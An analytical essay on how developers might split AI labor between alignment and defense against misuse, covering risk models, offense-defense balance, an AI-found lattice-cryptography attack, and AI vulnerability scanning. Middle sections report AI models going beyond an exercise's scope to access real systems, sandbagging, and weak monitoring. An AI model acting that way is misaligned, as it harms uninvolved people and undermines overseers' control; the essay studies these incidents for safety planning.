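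The chance of survival is 0.876 with all the labor on alignment and 0.789 with all of it on defense. The best plan puts about a third of the labor on defense (*d* = 0.33) and reaches 0.899. An even split reaches 0.892, so even a sizable departure from the best split lowers the chance only slightly, as long as the developer doesn't neglect the larger risk.

At the best split, another hour of labor reduces risk by the same amount whether it goes to defense or alignment. Since an hour removes the same percentage of either risk, this happens when the two remaining risks are equal, here at about 5.2 percent each. Misalignment starts as the larger risk, so alignment needs more of the labor, and defense gets about a third. If *m*₀ and *a*₀ are the starting risks of misuse and misalignment, the best share for defense is *d* = 1/2 − ln(*a*₀/*m*₀)/4, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Defense would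 get nothing if the misuse risk started below 2.7 percent and the misalignment risk still started at 20 percent.

No dates appear in the formula, and (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*) comes to the same number whichever catastrophe threatens first. A world that survives a pandemic in year 4 and loses control to AI in year 7 has failed, just like a world that succumbs to the pandemic. (The model does ignore the three extra years, which would matter to the people living in them.)

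Nobody knows the starting risks with confidence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one insider's estimate, but that covers only the size of a risk. A planner also needs to know how much of the risk a given amount of labor would remove. The table shows how the best share changes under different assumptions about how labor reduces risk.

| Change to the model | Best share for defense | Survival at that share | Survival with all labor on alignment |
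|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.899 | 0.876 |
| Defense labor works half as well | 0.22 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| Defense labor works a quarter as well | 0 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Alignment can use at most 40 percent of the labor | 0.60 | 0.883 | 0.819 |
| Defense labor also lowers misalignment risk, a quarter as well as alignment labor does | 0.45 | 0.908 | 0.876 |

Returns on defense are probably low where deployment takes most of the time. Once defense labor is only a quarter as effective, every hour does more good in alignment, even though misuse is still a 10 percent risk.

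The 40 percent limit represents alignment work that people or AI systems must do in sequence, like Cotra's chain of dependent insights. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, an essay against the plan of having AI systems do the alignment research, compares the problem to an excavation. Many workers can shovel sand, but underneath there may be bedrock that only a breakthrough of genius can get through. The essay presents this as a reason for pessimism about the plan. In the model, it is also a reason to put most of the labor on defense, since alignment can't use that labor anyway.

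If alignment is merely hard, however, the best share for defense barely changes. It falls only from 0.33 to 0.32 if every hour of alignment labor achieves half as much. The labor is less effective, but it also leaves more risk to work on, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

### When the order does matter

The order of the dangers matters again when labor arrives over time. Suppose a company has 1 unit of AI labor now and will have 10 units later, with the same starting risks and returns as before. If misuse strikes before the later labor arrives and misalignment strikes after, the whole present unit should go to defense, because alignment will get the 10 later units anyway. The chance of survival is then about 0.986, compared with 0.900 if the present unit goes to alignment. If the order is reversed, the present unit should go to alignment, which gives a 0.973 chance of survival, compared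 with 0.800 if it goes to defense.

These results are unrealistically neat because the formula lets 10 units of labor remove practically all of the later risk. A more cautious assumption is that the 10 later units together do only as much for alignment as 1 unit does now. If misuse comes first, the best share of present labor for defense is 0.83 under this assumption. That is still two and a half times the share in the model without dates, although neither risk is larger.

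Waiting for cheap AI labor works only if that labor can finish the job in time. Extra labor does little to speed up work that must be done in sequence. So the 40 percent limit, which is a reason to put spare labor into defense, is also a reason to keep some alignment work going from the start, even if misuse is the binding risk.

A more distant danger can also be more urgent if preparing for it takes longer. Suppose misaligned AI becomes dangerous in year 4 and the alignment work takes two years. Suppose also that an engineered pandemic would come in year 6, and that building the factories and filling the stockpiles to prepare for it takes five years. The pandemic preparations must then begin by year 1, and the alignment work by year 2.

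An early disaster might also interrupt work on later dangers. In the model, the best split lowers the misalignment risk to about 5 percent. If a pandemic or the collapse of power grids stopped all alignment research, the risk would return to 20 percent for the survivors. The product formula therefore understates the value of early defense, but it is very uncertain by how much, because the same disaster could also stop AI development. The LessWrong author expected serious misuse to provoke restrictions, which would also delay the misalignment danger.

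Early misalignment can also make the AI labor itself unreliable. AI systems too weak to seize power might still do poor work on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate way in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, though the company thinks it could probably mitigate the harm. If unreliable AI halved the effect of all labor in the model, the best survival achievable under any division of the labor would fall from 0.899 to 0.836. Every version of the argument, including the misuse-first one, therefore requires enough early alignment work to make the labor trustworthy.

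### Which danger looks nearer in 2026

If any harm counted, misuse would already have come first. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, found many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but no good figures on how common they are. Criminals and state-associated groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It was still unclear how much a shortage of materials and equipment would hinder someone who had the instructions.

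A year ago, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas. AI agents could then reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. OpenAI's agents have since moved on to much longer tasks, though often with human help. The structural disruption that Bengio and colleagues found was real but far from catastrophic. They found no effect on total employment, some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing, and early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking.

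Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risks from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons on one scale. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compared these ratings with the previous ones and found that two had become worse, though neither went above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons changed after Anthropic discovered that a safeguard had been missing for eleven months. Because both are now rated "low", the ratings don't establish which danger is nearer.

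The missing safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Constantin (2026) reported the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The number in the headline shows how much traffic went unchecked, but not whether any contractor wanted a weapon. A public reply by Amodei, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, provides slightly more direct evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked "potential" attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, which leaves open how close any of them came to a working plan.

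METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, has done outside reviews of misalignment risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report.

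A finding of low risk that depends on models' limited abilities stops holding as the models improve. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to private data. METR again found that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Automated research could quickly make AI systems more capable and so bring the danger of misalignment closer.

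Some misaligned behavior has already affected outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

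Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Neither the 43 British runs nor this search shows how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, because the British runs were hacking exercises without safeguards and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

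People also disagree about what to call these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Mowshowitz's list of criticisms includes a letter, later walked back, in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Nobody has shown that the models were trying to gain lasting power, but the harm to the owner of a hacked system is much the same whether or not a criminal ordered the attack.

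Misuse is the nearer source of serious harm because it takes only a capable model and a person who wants to do damage, and such people already exist. The evidence on catastrophe is much thinner. It consists largely of companies' own tests and of ratings that outside reviewers only partly trust, and it is compatible with either misuse or misalignment coming first.

### Why misalignment might come first anyway

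Even if misalignment looks more distant than misuse today, it could arrive first if the risk grows faster. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that this risk will climb steeply around the point where AI could replace a large part of human cognitive labor, because several causes of risk grow together with capability. If AI is also improving quickly by then, the risk could go from small to large in a short time. Someone planning a biological attack would still have to obtain equipment and master laboratory techniques, and misalignment could overtake misuse during that delay.

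Redwood Research also expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before misaligned AI systems could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the AI systems working on defenses might already be too unreliable to trust while they are still too weak to take over.

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* adds the argument that AI is likely to accelerate capabilities research long before it helps much with alignment. Capabilities research has the quickly checked results that suit training, and alignment research mostly doesn't. AI has already contributed to chip design and faster matrix multiplication. Capabilities could also jump suddenly. AI systems that trained by playing Go against themselves reached superhuman strength within days or hours, and the author sees no reason to rule out a similar leap in a single training run of a general system. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner,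 so success there is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to score.

One commenter thought the essay's best argument was a point it made only in passing, that alignment research done by AI needs skilled people to tell good results from results that merely look good, both when training the systems and when using their output. Because few people have this skill, the commenter guessed that AI would speed up the research at most threefold, and might slow it down if mistakes slipped through. Another commenter was more hopeful about alignment work that resembles ordinary machine learning, and believed tools could make checking much faster. This commenter thought it all the more important to automate alignment research early because companies are going to automate AI research regardless.

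These arguments strengthen the case for worrying about misalignment first, but they don't all favor spending more AI labor on alignment. If the hopeful commenter is right, labor should move from defense to alignment now, as in the two-period example where misalignment comes first. But if the essay's author is right, more AI labor can't do the decisive part of alignment, however near the danger is. The sensible responses are then to slow down AI development and put scarce human experts on alignment, which leaves a good deal of AI labor for defense.

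### How successful alignment can make misuse worse

The order may also be reversed, with misuse becoming most dangerous after people have solved alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misalignment and misuse are both catastrophic dangers and that reducing one can increase the other. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, but an aspiring dictator couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan. An aligned AGI would carry out the plan, and would be more powerful than any tool a dictator has had.

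They don't think this follows from the meaning of alignment alone. Whether alignment invites misuse depends first on whose goals the system shares. A small group can turn a system that serves only its members against everyone else, but if the system serves every being whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside the group to harm in this way.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but still be too unreliable for an elaborate criminal scheme. Another might obey well enough to commit one catastrophic act on request and still be a takeover risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where the system shares its operators' current goals, from dynamic alignment, where it keeps following those goals as they change. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover, but it also makes long and complicated misuse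 possible.

Their practical evidence comes from today's training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more helpful, including to people with bad intentions, unless the models' training to avoid harm holds up. In constitutional AI, a variant of this method, a language model supplies the feedback instead of people. Its developers acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering changes a model's behavior by altering internal patterns that correspond to traits such as honesty, and it can make a model less honest as easily as more honest.

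The danger also depends on how much access people have. Any user can try to talk a model out of its safeguards. Retraining it requires at least a retraining interface from the company. Altering its internal patterns requires the model itself, which people normally get by working for the developer, stealing the model or downloading it if the developer has released it. A developer's staff can therefore misuse a model most easily, and a government might force them to do so. Even corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, can enable misuse, since whoever can correct the system can also give it a new purpose. *The AI alignment paradox* makes the stronger claim that better aligned models may be easier to misalign, and illustrates it with three attacks on language models that are possible with existing technology.

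Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They mention two experiments in which a language model did not significantly change how workable people's plans for a biological attack were, compared with internet access alone, and more recent company tests in which it helped somewhat. They also looked at only a few alignment methods. The mechanism is still believable enough to include in a plan. Suppose, in the invented model, that putting all labor on alignment would raise misuse risk by about 65 percent, and that smaller amounts would raise it by less. The best share for defense then rises from 0.33 to 0.45, and the chance of survival with all labor on alignment falls from 0.876 to 0.813.

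Some social measures lower one risk without raising the other, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements." Their candidates include easing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before a model's release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. They also see promise in technical research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behavior stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. AI labor could contribute to that research whichever danger comes first.

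Concerns about misuse and misalignment conflict most over how fast to develop AI. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes a developer that worries mainly about misuse and considers itself more ethical than its rivals. This developer has a reason to build AGI before they do, and the resulting race leaves everyone less time for alignment. On most other questions, such as audits, licenses and control of computing power, the same measures help against both dangers. A company that adopts the version of the argument in which misuse comes first should therefore be suspicious if it concludes that it must move faster.

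Defensive technology also works better against some kinds of misuse than others. In *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, Shlegeris distinguishes the danger that AI gives many people the power to do great harm from the danger that people who are already powerful use it to entrench themselves. Vaccines, filters and secure software can help with the first danger. They do much less about a government or company that uses its own AI system to take control, because the system's legitimate owners have authorized the misuse. Shlegeris recommends transparency and robust governance against this second danger, and warns that talking about "misuse" in general can lead people to overinvest in technical fixes.

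## How to tell whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers

Giving AI labor to defenders does little good if the result helps attackers just as much. A program that finds software flaws helps both the company that wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to break in. Researchers weigh the two effects using the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbor that spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1. A technology is protective if it makes attackers spend more for every dollar defenders spend.

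Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that an offense-defense balance is specific to a particular goal, form of conflict and set of opponents. AI therefore has no single balance. The same model might make a bank's computers easier to protect and a biological virus easier to design. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes the point that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, so the history of war deaths can't settle which side a technology helps. Deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight.

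### Four questions to ask about a technology

Nobody can calculate the balance for a tool that doesn't exist yet, but four questions give a rough answer:

1. Who gets the tool first, and how long is the head start?
2. Does an attacker need to succeed only once?
3. Does the fix spread more cheaply than the attack?
4. Can someone turn the defense into an attack?

A tool that both sides will eventually have can be protective if defenders get it early enough. Suppose a software company gets a flaw-finding program six months before criminals do. Customers who take four months to install the repairs are safe before criminals get the program, while those who take eight are exposed for two months. This is the reasoning behind giving defenders early access to new AI models.

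Head starts may be short, though, because attackers don't need an AI company's resources. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes how two academics used AI agents to look for weaknesses in published cryptographic designs. They found failures in eight, including a voting protocol that fails to let coerced voters hide how they voted. The failures were in the designs and did not break the underlying mathematical assumptions.

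The second question matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic, as with the release of a pandemic virus, and less when some failures are tolerable, as with bank fraud. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts and attackers make 100 independent attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. To lower that chance to 1 percent, the defense has to stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

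AI makes it cheaper to search for new attacks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) estimates that a team of six experts might spend a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, each AI idea could be a million times less likely to work and still be as good a use of money. This applies only to problems where it is cheap to check whether a method works. Defenders can run the same search, but they then have to fix the weaknesses they find.

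The cost of repairs depends heavily on the field. A company can copy a software patch almost for free, whereas a vaccine needs factories and people to deliver it. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* uses a study by the research organization RAND to explain why biology favors attackers. Pathogens copy themselves, and one vial costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and keep trying until someone intervenes, while defenders facing a pandemic threat must succeed every time. The defenders' one advantage is that they can work mostly in the open, with far more money and better facilities.

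These differences mean that a neutral tool may not be good enough. Protein design software can help people design both vaccines and pathogens. Moulange argues that even if it improves both equally, the attacker gains more, because everything after the design stage already favors the attacker. Bengio and colleagues also warn that research meant for defense can aid attackers.

Moulange's example of a tool that does favor defenders is software that can tell whether someone engineered a microbe and trace it to a region or even a laboratory. Someone who expects to be identified has a reason not to attack. He thinks such tools offer no offensive advantage, which seems slightly too strong, since attackers might use them to learn what investigators look for. He also recommends asking two questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, before developing anything. How long would it take a major rival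 nation to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would it take a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s?

### What happens when both sides have more labor

AI will probably increase the labor available to both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that even equal increases often favor one side. Their main example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's developers and users. An attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that defenders have missed.

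Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker makes *A* units of effort and the defender makes *D*, and each unit finds one flaw on average. If the two sides search independently and neither runs out of flaws, the expected number of zero days is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws.

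| Effort by each side | Zero days the attacker can expect | Attacker effort needed to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | about 1 | 100 |

When attackers and defenders both search a little for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero days. Once each side is finding more than half of the flaws, the defender has already found most of what the attacker discovers, so more effort gives the attacker fewer zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

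The last column shows that defensive effort, starting with the first unit, increases the work an attacker must do to find each zero day. Attackers do better early on only because their own effort is growing too. Giving AI labor only to defenders therefore helps at every stage, while releasing a slightly better search tool to everyone could help attackers. If defenders used a head start to put in 80 units against the attacker's 50, the attacker could expect 10 zero days instead of 25.

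The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, so it is of little use for a company whose programmers create them faster than its defenders find them. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although customers still have to install the fix. But automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this overlap favors the defender. In the extreme case where equal effort always turns up identical flaws, the attacker gets no zero days. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expected defenders to win in the long run only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

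The same pattern appears in ground invasions, where a large army can fill the gaps that a small one would leave in its line. The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage is enough to hold each point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet both conditions. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, the defender fires 10 interceptors, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, 5 missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, 50 get through. The defender can't build a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

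A planner can therefore ask whether a defense could ever cover every threat it needs to. A fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws, so defenders could in principle fix them all. If each vaccine targets one pathogen, an attacker can keep adding pathogens that need new vaccines, whereas air filters work against many airborne pathogens at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so this comparison of vaccines and filters only extends their reasoning.

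A shift toward defense doesn't always make states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive arsenals to deter attacks and any war is large. If offense starts with a large advantage, a small improvement in defense could therefore leave both states worse off. This matters for military technology, but much less for vaccines or secure software, which don't force an opponent to maintain an arsenal.

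### Whether AI favors attackers by its nature

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, responded to Buterin's program by warning that AI may inherently favor attackers over defenders in at least one area, the manipulation of people. An attacker can treat manipulation as an ordinary optimization problem, trying messages and keeping those that make people do what the attacker wants. Dai thinks teaching an AI system to protect people from this is much harder. The system would have to distinguish manipulation from a good argument that changes someone's mind, and there is no simple way to score that.

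Dai has related doubts about the rest of d/acc. Copies of one AI system could coordinate so easily that they take over much larger parts of the economy, which would work against decentralization. AI may also speed up science and technology more than philosophy, where answers are harder to check. People would then face new ethical problems faster than they learned to handle them.

The objection is convincing for manipulation but doesn't apply to every field. In software, a defender can rerun an attack after a repair to see whether it still works, which gives an AI system clear feedback on defensive work too. A useful fifth question is which side's success is easier to measure.

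In an interview about d/acc, Buterin argued that one vulnerable field isn't necessarily a disaster, because fields where defense is strong can compensate for fields where offense is strong. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it isn't clear physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. A critic replied that nuclear weapons make physical warfare heavily favor offense, and that strong cyberdefense doesn't make up for weakness against biological attack.

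Both can be right, depending on how an attack works. Strength in one field compensates for weakness in another only when attackers have to get past both. Suppose someone has to steal an AI model, use it to design a virus and then get a laboratory to make the DNA. If defenders independently stop each step half the time, one attempt in eight succeeds. Better computer security can then prevent a biological attack by stopping the theft, but it doesn't help if the attacker can use a freely available model instead. Cyberdefense also can't stop a virus that is already spreading.

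### From a protective tool to protected people

Moulange's plan for defensive acceleration has three steps. A government or funder first chooses the areas that matter most to its strategy and looks within them for technologies likely to favor defense. It then applies differential technology development to those technologies. Finally, it plans in advance how defenders will get and use them, and carries out that plan. For Britain, Moulange took the priority area from the government's Strategic Defence Review, which describes chemical and biological defense as urgent.

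Moulange thinks people neglect the third step most. Researchers often announce that an AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether developers need it, whether it is better than what they already use, or whether they can get it running. Commercial priorities can also get in the way. He mentions that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

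He proposes checking that defenders want a tool, giving them early prototypes and measuring how much the tool helps them. Researchers already run randomized trials of how much AI helps undergraduates with laboratory biology, and he wants similar trials with professional defenders. Running both kinds of trial on the same tool would give some direct evidence of which side gains more, although a laboratory exercise can't reproduce a real attack or emergency.

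### A test case from cryptography

In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal research version of Claude found. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one paper described new methods of attack and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The same kind of AI labor therefore produced work for both attackers and defenders.

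A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic today. Post-quantum cryptography replaces it with encryption based on mathematical problems that should be hard even for such a machine. The leading kind uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency NIST has based two of its standards on them, ML-KEM for creating encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

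Anthropic's attack does exploit it. For a fixed number of structured blocks, a quantum computer's work grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each block. This is much slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, when *n* is 1,024, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is 2^100, while 2^*n* is 2^1,024. Doubling *n* multiplies the first number by about two million and squares the second.

However, the standards gain extra security by adding more blocks, not by using larger ones. They keep *n* at 256, and the added blocks vastly increase the computation the attack needs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation, and even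 they are far out of practical reach.

Even so, CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had wondered for years why the standards didn't use less structured lattices and accept larger keys. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he wrote that his fears seemed well founded, though he saw no imminent danger.

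Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He maintains a widely used cryptography library, and thought the result should increase confidence in the standards, because AI companies were evidently examining them and this was the best attack they had found. That is reasonable, but how much a failed search should reassure us depends on how much effort went into it. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks, and how much work they put into each.

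CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace one method quickly. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up their planned transition, starting with high-risk systems.

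The attack paper does very well on the first of the four questions. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack, so defenders may have years to respond. Anthropic had shared the findings with several of the panel's members on November 16, two weeks before publication. The paper didn't stay fully secret even for those two weeks. A cryptocurrency executive posted a scrambled version of its title, and someone used AI models to guess it. Aaronson saw little reason for Anthropic to have held the paper back once rumors were circulating, since the attack was no immediate threat.

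The other answers favor attackers more. One practical break of an encryption standard would expose everyone who relies on it. An attack method is very easy to copy, while replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Attackers can also record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 15 and medical records must stay secret for 10 years, hospitals need to stop sending them under that encryption by year 5. Publishing the attack also gives hostile governments a starting point for improving it.

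The labor was still probably protective, because it warned defenders while the attack was useless. Withholding the paper would have achieved little if other people's AI systems could soon find the same thing. But the benefit depends on how defenders respond. If the news had persuaded organizations to stay with older encryption, it would have left them worse protected. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised existing users of the standards to change nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried replacement was a greater risk than the attack.

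The three supporting papers are harder to use in an attack, but they don't protect people automatically either. CIRG thought Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't use. That evidence will protect many people only if it leads someone to standardize and adopt less efficient systems. For this reason, CIRG recommended that NIST prioritize more varied designs. Generous and colleagues doubt that such precautions are taken readily, because societies have long been reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never arrive.

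The judgment would be different for an attack on current encryption that works on ordinary computers, because defenders could have much less time. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which US agencies said affected some cryptography now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda inferred from the government's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of today's web traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Soghoian (2026) stressed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that these findings are separate from the lattice papers and that NIST's statement of confidence doesn't seem to cover them. Defenders have to decide what to replace first without official word on which algorithms are affected.

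## Using AI labor to find and fix software flaws

Software security is the main practical test of the argument, because more AI labor has gone into it than into any other defense. By late 2026, AI systems were finding flaws far faster than people could repair them, and people had not yet installed many of the finished repairs. This happened even though software should be one of the easier cases for the argument, since programs are quick to test and repairs are easy to copy.

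### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner never allowed, such as reveal a patient's records. Removing one takes six steps: find it, confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix, test the fix, and install it on every affected machine.

AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step in fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)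 reports that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Confirming a flaw means reproducing it, checking that an attacker could reach it and judging how serious it is. AI can do part of this work by attaching a working demonstration of the flaw to its report. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that such a demonstration more or less finishes the engineer's checking. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner. They accepted 85 as valid and new and 11 as duplicates, and rejected one.

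Maintainers can be much harder to convince. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, published 34 of the reports that Anthropic sent him. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Part of the difference may be that whether a real bug threatens anyone depends on what the software is supposed to protect against, which the maintainer knows best. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

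Someone who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately and gives the maintainers about 90 days before publishing it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner for projects that want reports sooner. It sends them AI-written reports that no person has checked, so the maintainers have to confirm the flaws themselves.

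AI can draft the fix as well, but someone still has to check that it removes the cause and breaks nothing else. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that security repairs sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code can go faster because they don't depend on an outside volunteer. Anthropic's business customers used its scanning tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its release.

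Installing the fix is often the slowest step. The ratings firm Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others (covered in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before the largest wave of flaws found by AI, so the delays may have changed since.

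Most flaws are never attacked, but when attacks do come, they usually start soon after disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. In November the security company VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a program for running medical practices. Baines (2026) reported in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five newly cataloged flaws within 24 hours. A clinic that took the typical three months to update would have been exposed for nearly all of that time.

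### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders search critical software for flaws with Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (Daily Security Review, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, and in June it announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

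By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't see how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

The public record covers a separate part of the work, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list in May. Anthropic (2026) last updated the figures on November 2.

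| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 532 |

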